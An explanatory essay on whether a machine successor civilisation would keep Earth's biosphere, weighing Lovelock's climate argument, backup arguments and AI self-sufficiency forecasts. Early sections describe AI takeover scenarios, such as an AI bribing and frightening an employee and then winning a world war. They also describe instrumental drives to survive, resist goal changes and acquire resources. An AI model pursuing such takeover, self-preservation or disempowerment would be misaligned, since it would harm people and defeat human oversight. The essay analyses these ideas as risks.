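# Would an AI or robot successor civilisation preserve Earth's biosphere? The case for keeping life as a backup

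## What would it mean for a machine civilisation to preserve the biosphere?

The biosphere is all living things on Earth together with the air, water and soil that they maintain. The geologist Eduard Suess coined the word in 1875 for the part of the planet's surface where life exists, though biologists have since found microbes in rock more than five kilometres down. Almost no matter enters or leaves the biosphere, but energy does. Photosynthesis captures around 100 terawatts of sunlight, and most life depends on that energy. Life has existed on Earth for at least 3.5 billion years.

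A successor civilisation is a society of AI systems and robots that has replaced humans in running industry and the planet. None exists, and researchers disagree about whether one ever will, but the idea is old. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of writing about self-reproducing machines, goes back to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who raised the prospect of humans becoming servants to machines. Much of that literature concerns the fate of people, which is a separate question from the fate of forests, fisheries and soil bacteria. A successor civilisation might keep these because they are useful to it, or clear them away to use the sunlight, land and carbon for something else.

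### How machines could come to run the planet

The most familiar route is a seizure of power, in which AI systems with goals of their own disable the people and institutions that could stop them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes one such scenario in detail. A social media AI obtains a copy of a more general system by bribing and frightening an employee. The two systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A world war follows, and the humans allied with the machines win. The machines then build a robot economy that does not need people, and only then begin "harvesting the organic biosphere" for building materials and fuel. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that expert opinion varies greatly on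 whether humans will lose control of AI systems at all.

Machines could gradually replace people without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers. Firms that replace their staff with faster and cheaper machines outcompete firms that don't, and each replacement weakens that dependence. In the extreme case, machines outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials. Critch and Tsimerman also describe a version in which solar panels are more profitable than crops, so they cover the farmland and most people starve, though nobody intended this.

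People could also give the planet away on purpose. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel's definition of AI successionists as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir". Torres adds that many enthusiasts for a posthuman future reject this view because they want the heirs to be transformed humans, with minds uploaded to computers. Others are resigned to losing control. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with someone building AI at one of the big laboratories, who did not prefer rule by AI but could see no other option once superintelligence arrives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes handovers like these, in which humans passively cede control, from seizures, in which AI systems actively undermine it.

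Finally, humans might die out from some other cause and leave machines running. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, imagine climate change or incurable viruses bringing humanity close to extinction, and propose building humanoid robots beforehand to carry on what is valuable in people. They admit that the plan suits a slow disaster, since a sudden nuclear war would leave time to build few successors or none. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery* (2022) proposes an AI that could mine, refine and build on its own, outlive humanity, and then recreate humans from leftover DNA. This reverses the roles in the backup argument, which is that machines should keep life because life could survive a disaster that destroys machines and then rebuild them.

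Machines might not carry on alone. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), which is about falling populations, treats machines as tools and predicts that they will stop once the last human has died and nobody needs them. That is probably right about most machines in use today. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. A successor civilisation therefore requires self-sufficient AI as well as the absence of people in charge. Self-sufficient AI would have enough robots, factories, mines and power plants to maintain and expand itself without human work.

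### Reasons to keep a cow

A farmer who keeps a cow for its milk has an instrumental reason to keep it, meaning that the cow serves another goal. The farmer's daughter is fond of the cow and wants it to live whether or not it gives milk. For her, the cow's life has final value, meaning that she wants it for its own sake. While the cow gives milk, an onlooker could not tell the two attitudes apart, because both people feed it. If the milk dried up, the farmer would lose the instrumental reason to keep the cow, but the daughter would still want it to live.

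The same distinction applies to machines, though "wanting" here doesn't imply feelings. In this sense, an AI system wants an outcome if it reliably picks actions that it predicts will lead to that outcome.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, offers two theses about what such a system would want. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system could be very skilled at these and use that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to calculate the decimals of pi for ever. Bostrom argues that even if some moral truths would move anyone who fully grasped them, a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

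*Do Androids Dream of Endangered Sheep?*, a 2018 post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, raises the possibility that empathy for animals or a taste for natural beauty could emerge in any sufficiently advanced intelligence. If the orthogonality thesis is true, nobody can count on that. But the thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't rule out designers building in a concern for living things, and it gives no more reason to expect that an AI would hate nature than that it would love it.

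Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims would help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The machine that calculates pi will calculate more digits if it still exists next year, so it has a reason to survive. It also has reasons to stop anyone changing its goal, to learn more and to improve its technology. It has a reason to acquire resources too, because with mature technology matter and energy can serve nearly any purpose. Bostrom extends this argument to self-copying probes that spread through space, and notes that humans "certainly constitute physical resources".

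People usually cite instrumental convergence as grounds for expecting machines to use forests up, but the aims it predicts, such as survival and learning, also give machines reasons to keep them. A civilisation that aims to survive wants protection against disasters, and Bostrom lists backup systems among the things an AI might spend spare resources on. A civilisation that aims to learn wants information. Legal Planet argues that data grows more valuable as its owner gets better at analysing it, so a coral reef would be an immense database to a very intelligent machine, holding chemistry it could copy and lessons about complex systems. Knowing that a farmer wants to make money does not tell us whether he will keep a cow for milk or slaughter it for beef. Similarly, instrumental convergence gives a rough idea of what machines would need, but whether a forest supplies more of it standing or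 cleared depends on physics, biology and cost.

Philosophers also dispute how much the thesis can predict. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to inferring that something "useful for many goals" is "likely to be pursued", and then that it is likely to be "pursued to a catastrophic degree". Money would help Thorstad with many things, yet Thorstad would not rob a bank even if escape were certain, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. Thorstad is challenging the prediction that AI will disempower humanity, but the same objection applies to both sides of the argument about nature. Machines could use the land under every forest, and living forests are useful too, but neither fact establishes whether machines would clear all the forests or keep them.

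Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic, and finds some truth in the claim that they would. Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function (its scoring of possible outcomes) at random, and then asks which steps the agent would more likely than not take. Often, though, an observer who does not know the agent's goals cannot rank its options by how much power they bring, and the result then predicts nothing. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. A successor civilisation that acted as a single agent would fit that description, but one that had grown out of gradual replacement, with many machine-run firms competing for sites and energy, might not.

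The route to succession matters here because Bostrom's two other grounds for predicting what machines will do apply only to some routes. If designers manage to install a goal, the machines will pursue it, so a planned handover could in principle include instructions about wildlife. Minds copied from human brains might inherit human attachments, including those to landscapes and animals, provided the copying and later upgrades do not corrupt them. If systems whose goals nobody intended seize power, neither ground applies and only the convergent reasons remain. Those offer weak protection. Bostrom warns against relying on instrumental values for safe conduct, since an agent that cooperates because it serves its goals will stop when something else serves them better.

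### Four things "preserve" can mean

A rainforest and a hard drive full of rainforest genomes are both, in a sense, nature preserved. At least four outcomes need separate names.

The most demanding form of preservation is leaving wild nature alone. Machines would confine their mines, factories and power stations to part of the planet. Elsewhere, ecosystems would continue unmanaged at roughly their present scale, and species would evolve and die out naturally.

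In a managed reserve, life also persists outdoors, but machines decide what lives where and in what numbers. Human conservation already leans this way, and it is selective. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, observes that people rally round pandas while the giant earwig goes extinct, and that many would gladly eliminate malaria-carrying mosquitoes. It also asks whether people with unlimited technology would let parasitic wasps keep eating their way out of living prey or re-engineer them to lay their eggs in plants. Machines with some drive to preserve nature might alter it just as freely, following preferences that humans would find harder to guess. A reserve could therefore be large, green and full of animals, yet contain very little that a present-day ecologist would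 recognise.

A machine civilisation could keep a small living sample, such as seed banks, frozen cells and a few sealed tanks, or stored records, such as genome sequences and scans. Either would take up far less room than a working biosphere, but neither would maintain the planet's air, water or soil. Legal Planet's argument from data may only justify keeping a sample or records. Some of what the post lists, such as the information in DNA, could be stored. The rest, including how DNA gives rise to organisms and how species interact, is harder to record while much of it remains unknown.

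The biosphere is destroyed when it stops working as a system, even if some organisms survive. If machines paved the continents and boiled the seas, microbes might still live deep in the crust, but the machines would not have preserved the biosphere.

Anyone arguing for keeping life therefore needs to specify which of these outcomes the argument supports. If machines needed plants to regulate the climate, they would need them over a large area, though the species might not matter. If they wanted life only for study, they might need only a warehouse to keep it in.

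### Humans and the rest of life

Writers on AI risk mostly define disaster by what happens to people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human influence over the future, all of which are outcomes for humans. In principle, Earth could lose most of its wild species without any of these happening. Humans could also go extinct while forests stayed healthy. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, a robotics company at war with governments releases pathogens that target humans, which would leave most other species better off.

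People as they now live need crops, soil and breathable air, so keeping many of them alive would mean keeping a fair amount of other life as well. The rest of the biosphere depends less on people, since it existed without them for billions of years.

Machines would also have different reasons for how they treated humans and how they treated other life. Humans, unlike a mangrove swamp, can fight back, sabotage power lines or build a rival AI, and Bostrom mentions that they might be threats as well as resources. But humans can also repair equipment and follow instructions, which might give machines a reason to keep them that would not apply to beetles. Machines might also value humans and other life differently on moral grounds. Lavazza and Vilaça hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value, but acknowledge that some people think human life has none when compared with terrestrial life as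 a whole, which humans endanger. A machine civilisation that took the latter view might protect nature from humans. *If Anyone Builds It* concludes that even an AI with a real drive towards ecological preservation might not be good for humanity.

### The main answers

Writers have given roughly five answers to the question of what machines would do with the biosphere. The scientist James Lovelock believed that they would need it, because living things keep the planet fit for machines too. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge voiced a second view, that they will keep life as insurance against a disaster that only life survives. Legal Planet's answer is that they will keep it to learn from. A fourth answer is that they will keep it for their reputation or out of moral concern; *epistle to the successor*, an open letter to a future AI, recommends sustaining life on Earth as a signal to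 prospective collaborators. The AI researcher Nate Soares defends the fifth, that they will consume it, because its matter and energy would serve their goals better in some other form.

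## Would machines depend on humans and other living things?

A successor civilisation would have a strong reason to keep living things if it could not run without them. It might need people to do some of its work, and plants and microbes to keep the planet cool enough for electronics. Present-day AI does need people. According to a post on Oxford University Press's blog, AI exists only as information in hardware that humans build and maintain.

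### How soon could machines do without human work?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, suggests imagining that a plague kills every human. Self-sufficient AI would keep running, and would mine quartz, refine it into silicon and make new chips. An AI system that killed everyone before it could do all this would soon stop working too, so Cotra thinks any AI that set out to make humans extinct would probably need to be self-sufficient first.

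Cotra thinks machines will more likely than not reach this point within 10 years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, perhaps tens of thousands, but these are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that their main weakness is software, in which case improving it could quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies fall short too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Robots can dance, because that is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentions the roboticist Rodney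 Brooks's argument that nobody yet has sensors that could record the touch data a robot would need to learn from. She has also heard the reply that cameras on self-driving cars are worse than human eyes, but engineers made up for this with lidar and radar. Lee concedes that clumsy hands might be good enough for most jobs if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

Lee worries at least as much about upkeep. Six years before the debate, he went to see the small wheeled robots that the company Starship uses to deliver lunches at a university. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He isn't sure why, but suspects repair costs, the need for human helpers and low profits. Humanoid robots are much more complicated. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour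 or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts.

Machines would also need enough robots to replace human workers. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently do the work that keeps AI running. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. If none wore out, there would be about 10 million after ten years and more than 100 million after fourteen. On numbers alone, Cotra's forecast is therefore feasible if output of robots that can replace people is already doubling, or if machines learn to manage with fewer robots. Lee doesn't think output of such robots has begun doubling. He allows 10 to 20 years to get from the first good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

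He also expects the last few tasks to be the hardest to automate. For most jobs, a specialised robot bolted to a factory floor is cheaper than a humanoid one, as long as a person is there to bring it parts and fix it. This arrangement might automate 99% of the work but would still need the person. The remaining tasks are scattered around the world, in mines, up telephone poles and in the crawl spaces under buildings, so a few people in one place could not do them all. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled people, directed by an AI through cameras and earpieces, might be enough. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, though he agrees that a society relying on human workers in this way would be possible a decade or more before a fully self-sufficient one. Cotra thinks the number matters for safety, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people could rely on coerced workers or willing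 defectors.

Machines would also need the workers' tacit knowledge, which people have from experience but have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge already, because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first argument is more convincing for chip factories than for their many small suppliers, which, as Collier observes, may have less incentive to automate. For the suppliers, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots,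 which she expects to pick up many physical skills at once, as language models learned to write code and answer history questions by training on a very broad range of text.

Robots may not be the only route. Cotra can imagine a superintelligent AI directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to make one that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a bird. Biology does offer a lot to copy. According to Oxford University Press's blog, DNA stores one bit of information in fewer than 50 atoms, and the working parts of cells are about as small as they could be. Machines that took this route would have a reason to study living things, but once they had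 their designs they might need only tanks of engineered cells.

On these forecasts, the need for human work would protect people for 10 to 50 years, with a modest chance that it would last for ever. It would protect only tens of millions of people, less than 1% of humanity. It would protect even less of the rest of life, because that many workers could live off a small part of today's farmland. Machines would also have a reason to end the arrangement early, since workers can sabotage what they maintain.

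### Lovelock's argument

Lovelock thought that machines would need the rest of life for much longer. In the 1970s he and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps Earth fit for life. His book *Novacene* (2019) extends this to machines. *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Lovelock, 2020), an article adapted from the book, uses "cyborg" to mean a self-sufficient being made of engineered materials, which need not include any flesh. Lovelock expects cyborgs to develop from today's AI and become thousands or even millions of times more intelligent than people. He tells readers not to fear them because, "initially at least", they will need humans and the whole organic world to regulate the climate.

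The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and life has so far helped to offset this by removing carbon dioxide, a greenhouse gas, from the air. Powell, in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, reports Lovelock's view that neither people nor cyborgs could tolerate temperatures much above 50 °C. If so, machines on Earth need the same cooling that life does, and Lovelock infers that they will keep the system that provides it. In *James Lovelock*, an interview with BBC Science Focus, he adds that plants have to stay because something must turn sunlight into energy and food. That point is weak, since solar panels turn sunlight into energy and machines don't eat, so his argument rests on climate.

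### How could living things regulate a planet's temperature?

Many biologists disliked the Gaia hypothesis. In *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, Appleyard recalls that Stephen Jay Gould called it "a metaphor, not a mechanism" and that Richard Dawkins thought it conflicted with Darwinian evolution. Plants compete with each other and cannot plan, so it was hard to see how they could regulate a planet's climate.

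Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson answered in 1983 with Daisyworld, a computer model of an imaginary planet where only black and white daisies grow. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, while white daisies reflect it and cool theirs. When the planet is cold, black daisies grow better because they are warmer, and as they spread they warm the whole planet. When it gets too warm, white daisies grow better and cool it as they spread. The temperature therefore stays roughly constant while the star's output changes, though the daisies do nothing except grow where they can. But once white daisies cover all the available ground, they can't reflect any more light, and if the star keeps brightening they eventually die.

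Daisyworld proves that regulation without foresight is possible, but not that Earth works this way, because Lovelock and Watson chose daisies whose colour helps both the daisy and the planet. On Earth, the process that matters most over long periods is the weathering of rock. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) describes how it works. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, some of which dissolves in rain. The rain reacts with silicate rocks to form calcium and bicarbonate, which run off into the sea. Sea creatures build shells out of them, and the shells collect on the seabed as calcium carbonate. Earth's moving plates eventually drag this carbonate down into the mantle, where heat and pressure turn it back into silicate rock and free the carbon dioxide for volcanoes to release again.

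Rain weathers rock faster when the climate is warmer, so the carbon cycle acts as a thermostat. If the Sun brightens, weathering removes carbon dioxide faster than volcanoes replace it, so the greenhouse effect weakens and the planet cools. If the planet gets too cold, weathering slows and carbon dioxide builds up. The cycle takes about half a million years to respond.

A lifeless planet could have this thermostat too, since calcium carbonate would settle out of seawater without shellfish once enough had built up. But life speeds up weathering. Schwartzman (1994), in *Biotic enhancement of weathering redux*, explains that plants and microbes add acids to the soil and, above all, hold it in place. Soil keeps water in contact with an enormous number of small mineral grains, most of which wind and rain would carry away from bare ground.

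Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, use a standard formula for the weathering rate:

$$\frac{W}{W_0} = e^{(T - T_0)/T_e}\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here W is the rate of weathering, T is the planet's average temperature and p is the amount of carbon dioxide in the soil. The zeros mark reference values close to those of the recent past. T<sub>e</sub> is the warming that makes weathering about 2.7 times faster, and β sets how strongly weathering responds to carbon dioxide. In the long run, weathering has to remove as much carbon dioxide as volcanoes release. Suppose life makes weathering ten times faster than it would be without life at the same temperature and carbon dioxide level. If life vanished, weathering would fall to a tenth of its former rate. Carbon dioxide would then build up and warm the planet until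 weathering returned to that rate.

### How much does life cool the Earth?

The Christian Science Monitor's *How Organic Life Makes Earth Livable* quotes the best-known calculation, which David Schwartzman and Tyler Volk published in Nature in 1989. If life speeds up weathering by 10, 100 or 1,000 times, a lifeless Earth would be about 15, 30 or 45 °C warmer than today, respectively. They preferred the two higher figures because a lifeless planet would have almost no soil, and concluded that without life Earth would be too hot for nearly everything except primitive microbes.

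The size of this factor is disputed, and nobody can measure it directly because no land surface on Earth is completely lifeless. Schwartzman cites a study of lichen on Hawaiian lava that found a factor of 10 to more than 100, though other researchers questioned that result. Schwartzman also cites a comparison in the Swiss Alps that found weathering about seven times faster where there was vegetation. After reviewing field and laboratory evidence, Schwartzman and Volk (2014), in *Habitability for Complex Life and the Development and Self-Limitations*, still put the total at roughly a hundredfold. Graham and colleagues report that experiments on vascular plants, which include trees and grasses, suggest a factor of only 2 to 10. *Climate Cycling on Early Mars Caused by the Carbonate-Silicate Cycle* (2016) estimates that Earth would become about 7 °C warmer if land plants suddenly disappeared.

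Even unvegetated alpine rock has microbes on it, so the lower figures mostly measure what plants add to the effect of microbes. The higher figures compare all of life with none, so the two sets conflict less than they seem to. Machines that felled every forest but left microbes in the ground might therefore lose only the smaller part of the cooling.

Earth's average temperature is now about 15 °C. The Mars paper estimates that losing land plants would raise it to about 22 °C. Schwartzman and Volk's three cases give 30, 45 and 60 °C, and only the last exceeds the 50 °C that Lovelock thought machines could tolerate. The tropics would pass 50 °C before the global average did. Still, Lovelock's argument holds only if one of the higher estimates is right, because machines could presumably cope with an extra 7 °C.

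Lovelock can appeal to Earth's history. Retallack (2022), in *Biotic Enhancement of Weathering over the Past 3.7 Billion Years*, notes that the Sun has become 30% brighter over four billion years, yet Earth's water has never completely frozen or boiled away. He proposes that life kept the temperature stable by evolving better ways to weather rock. But chemistry might have kept Earth habitable without life. Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies*, simulated a lifeless Earth from its core to its atmosphere. After 4.5 billion years, their planet had oceans, almost no oxygen in its air, and an average temperature of about 14 °C, the same as Earth before the industrial revolution. They adjusted the model's clouds to get that temperature, so the match is not independent evidence, and they admit that the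 resulting cloud cover, only 8% of the planet, is probably unrealistic. Their result makes it plausible that a planet like Earth could stay habitable without life, but it does not show how hot Earth would get if machines removed its life.

### Would machines need that cooling before they could replace it?

Even if Schwartzman and Volk are right that life keeps Earth at least 30 °C cooler, machines would have plenty of time to find a substitute. In the formula that Haqq-Misra and Wolf use, the Sun brightens by 9.1% over the next billion years, or about 1% every 110 million years. If life disappeared tomorrow, the warming from slower weathering would also be gradual, building up over hundreds of thousands of years.

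Lovelock's own timescale weakens his case further. Appleyard, who helped him write *Novacene*, says Lovelock expected the age of cyborgs to last about a century, because things would change so fast in a world they dominated. In a century the Sun brightens by about a millionth of one per cent. Powell reports a very different figure, saying the Novacene could last about a billion years. The Sun's brightening would matter over a period that long, but few engineering problems would remain unsolved for most of it.

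The amount of carbon involved is also small by industrial standards. In *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension*, Jebari and Sandberg (2022) put the flow of carbon through weathering at about 0.2 gigatonnes a year, compared with about 7 gigatonnes from human activity. A machine industry that captured carbon at a thirtieth of the rate at which people now release it could remove as much as all the world's weathering does, including the weathering that would happen without life.

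Fossil fuels could make heat a problem for machines much sooner, and Lovelock's argument is stronger here. Machines that took over this century would inherit a warming planet. Living things exchange about 120 gigatonnes of carbon a year with their surroundings, 600 times the flow through weathering, so clearing the world's forests quickly could make the warming considerably worse within decades. This gives machines a reason to keep forests for a while, or at least to clear them slowly. But Lovelock did not expect machines to rely on forests to limit warming. Powell quotes his view that if people fail to deal with global warming, cyborgs will do it with geoengineering, perhaps by covering large areas of the Earth's surface with mirrors.

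Mirrors would also counter the Sun's brightening. Jebari and Sandberg consider a fleet of thin shades between the Earth and the Sun, which would have to block about 9.6% of sunlight a billion years from now. They calculate that a shade big enough to cover the whole Earth would weigh about 2 billion tonnes, equal to 31 years of present aluminium production, and that the fleet would have to grow by only one 100-metre square a year for the next billion years. They give the weight of each square as 15 kilograms, though their total implies something closer to 150. An industrial civilisation could easily launch either amount.

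Maintaining the fleet of shades would take more resources than expanding it. The shades would wear out, and they would drift out of position without active control. If each piece lasted a century, the finished fleet would need roughly 2 million tonnes of replacements a year, about 3% of current aluminium output. Jebari and Sandberg suggest that self-replicating machines could supply these by mining asteroids. They call automatic mining and manufacturing the most speculative part of the plan, but find it plausible within centuries or millennia. A self-sufficient machine civilisation would already have these on Earth, so it would have less to invent. It could also move its industry into space and avoid needing the shades.

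The need for a living thermostat would therefore protect life for a few centuries or millennia at most, and might not protect it at all. Only machines that looked half a million years ahead would have reason to worry about weathering, and they would see that they could build a replacement long before they needed one.

Lovelock accepted that the arrangement would be temporary. He thought cyborgs, which would need neither oxygen nor water, might eventually remake the planet to suit themselves, with silicon plants that generate electricity and trees that bear batteries instead of fruit. Without green plants, oxygen levels would fall and the sky would turn brown. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," he wrote, and he did not expect the cyborgs to grieve for humans.

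### How long does life have left, and could machines extend it?

Life cannot keep the planet cool for ever. As the Sun brightens, weathering removes more carbon dioxide from the air, which helps cool the planet but could eventually leave plants too little to grow. Most plants, including trees, use a form of photosynthesis called C3, which needs a fairly high concentration of carbon dioxide. C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, concentrate the gas inside their leaves and can live on far less.

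In 1982, Lovelock and Michael Whitfield made an early estimate of when plants would run short of carbon dioxide, using the minimum level C3 plants need. In 1992, Ken Caldeira and James Kasting used the much lower minimum for C4 plants and got a far longer time. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, estimated how long the air will stay rich in oxygen. They ran a model of the planet's chemistry about 400,000 times with different assumptions, kept the 4,787 runs that ended up resembling the present-day Earth, and continued those into the future. In these runs, oxygen falls abruptly once plants run short of carbon dioxide and the planet warms.

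| Study | Time left (billion years) | What comes to an end |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelock and Whitfield | 0.1 | C3 plants, from lack of carbon dioxide |
| Caldeira and Kasting | 0.9 | C4 plants, from lack of carbon dioxide |
| Ozaki and Reinhard | 1.08 ± 0.14 | Air with more than 1% of today's oxygen |
| Graham and colleagues | 1.6 to 1.86, if weathering responds weakly to heat | Land plants, from heat |
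| Haqq-Misra and Wolf | 1.35 to 1.87 | Plants, from lack of carbon dioxide or from heat |

The estimates have grown partly because researchers now think rock weathering speeds up less as the planet warms. Most earlier models assumed that 10 to 20 degrees of warming makes weathering about 2.7 times faster. Graham and colleagues argue from recent data that it takes 30 to 40 degrees. In that case, weathering removes much less carbon dioxide as the Sun brightens, and plants eventually die from heat rather than from a lack of carbon dioxide. Plants have also proved more heat-tolerant than people had assumed. One grass that grows in hot ground stays healthy through weeks of daily exposure to 65 °C if its roots contain a particular fungus infected with a particular virus.

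Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional climate model that warmed less than the simpler models did as the Sun brightened. They tested two extremes of how strongly weathering responds to heat. If it responds strongly, C4 plants run out of carbon dioxide in 1.35 billion years, though cacti and some water plants might last until 1.84 billion. If it hardly responds, the planet becomes too hot for most land plants in 1.68 billion years and for all of them in 1.87 billion. These dates are uncertain. In another three-dimensional model, the oceans start to boil away in about 1.1 billion years, which would end plant life sooner.

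Technology could postpone all these endings. Jebari and Sandberg argue that an advanced civilisation could keep the biosphere going for at least another billion years by building sunshades, releasing carbon dioxide from rock, or even using the gravity of passing asteroids to move the Earth further from the Sun. Their argument is addressed to ecocentrists, who hold that ecosystems matter for their own sake. Some ecocentrists would welcome the collapse of industrial civilisation, but Jebari and Sandberg conclude that they should want it to survive, since only an industrial civilisation could build a sunshade. The civilisation need not stay human. In an article about the paper in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Humanity*, Jebari says that much of the work could be automated, so people would only need to survive until the machines were running.

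This reverses Lovelock's argument, because life would depend on machines. It gives people who care about the biosphere a reason to want capable machines, but it doesn't give the machines a reason to care about the biosphere. If they stayed on Earth and shaded it to keep themselves cool, any remaining life would benefit by accident.

Jebari and Sandberg consider the objection that a civilisation able to save the biosphere could also destroy it. They reply that destroying it would take much more effort than extending its life, since life has survived asteroid impacts and would survive a nuclear winter. They admit that they cannot prove a future civilisation would choose to save it. Their own figures weaken the claim about effort. The shade that would protect life a billion years from now would block about a tenth of the sunlight reaching Earth. Ten times as much material, 2 billion tonnes in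 all, would block all of it and end photosynthesis almost everywhere on Earth.

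## How does the backup argument work?

Machines that could run the planet without any help from life might still keep the biosphere as a backup, just as people with electric light keep candles for power cuts. If a disaster disabled the machines but left some life intact, people or an intelligent species that evolved later might build machines again.

### Who has made the argument?

Vinge applied the backup argument to people rather than to nature. He expected a singularity, a point at which AI improves itself so quickly that nobody can foresee what follows. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), he doubted that AIs would exterminate humanity, because they would be wise enough to keep people as a fallback, since people can think without a vast network to connect them. His host asked how long AIs would be smart enough to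 exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them. "About four hours," Vinge said. He was probably half joking, but his answer implies that the argument protects nobody until the AIs have thought of it.

The economist James Miller interviewed Vinge for the book *Singularity Rising* (2012). In an online discussion the same year, Miller recalled two reasons Vinge had given for machines to keep people. One was that life resembles a program made of many small routines that call each other, so it is very hard to remove every dependency on it. The other was that if all the machines disappeared, people would build their way back to a singularity because that is in their nature, which makes them "a kind of backup system". The first reason would weaken as machines learned what they relied on. The backup argument could still hold, because it applies even to machines that need nothing from life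 in normal times.

In a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer using the name A. Nobody described how an AI might keep some people as emergency caretakers. A severe solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse could disable electronics but leave human brains unharmed. The AI would keep the caretakers' numbers low to save resources and reduce the risk of rebellion, and it would keep them comfortable so that they would want to repair it. A. Nobody thinks this is unlikely, because an AI could probably design better emergency systems. People under such tight control might also lose the ability to improvise, which was the reason for keeping them. Like a need for human workers, this plan would do little for the rest of nature.

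Three anonymous posts from 2025 extend the argument to all life. They appeared on the forum of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Advanced AI, Space, Life, Logics, Ethics* gives four reasons for a superintelligent AI to keep a diverse living world:

- Life can repair itself after a catastrophe and produce intelligent beings again.
- It adapts to new conditions without anyone directing it.
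- It works on different principles from machines.
- It has lasted for billions of years.

A longer post, *ASI Ad astra, if it ever gets created*, prioritises intelligent species, because they could rebuild AI soonest. It treats the rest of life as insurance in case those species die out too. It also argues that nobody could recreate a lost species from DNA alone, partly because young animals learn from their parents.

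These posts carry little authority. They are anonymous, give no credentials and cite only three papers, none about whether machines need a backup. The first post, *Goal retention AGI or ASI*, drew one sceptical reply, from someone who thought a superintelligence would leave the physical world behind. The posts also make their claim impossible to refute, because they attribute any AI's disagreement to faulty reasoning.

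The posts' four premises are still worth testing. Life's long record of survival is weaker evidence than implied in the posts, because a backup also has to rebuild machines, and life has produced an industrial civilisation only once that we know of. The claim that life works on different principles from machines matters most, because it is the reason to expect life to survive something that destroys them.

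### Why would a different kind of backup be safer?

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It had two units that measured its movements, one in use and one running as a backup. In *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the official inquiry board explains that the units had identical hardware and software, and that the software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. Part of the software kept running after lift-off, when it served no purpose on Ariane 5. The new rocket's flight path produced a number too large for this code to convert, and both units shut down almost simultaneously, as their specification required. The engineers had prepared for random hardware faults, which seldom strike two units at once, but this fault was in the design that both units shared.

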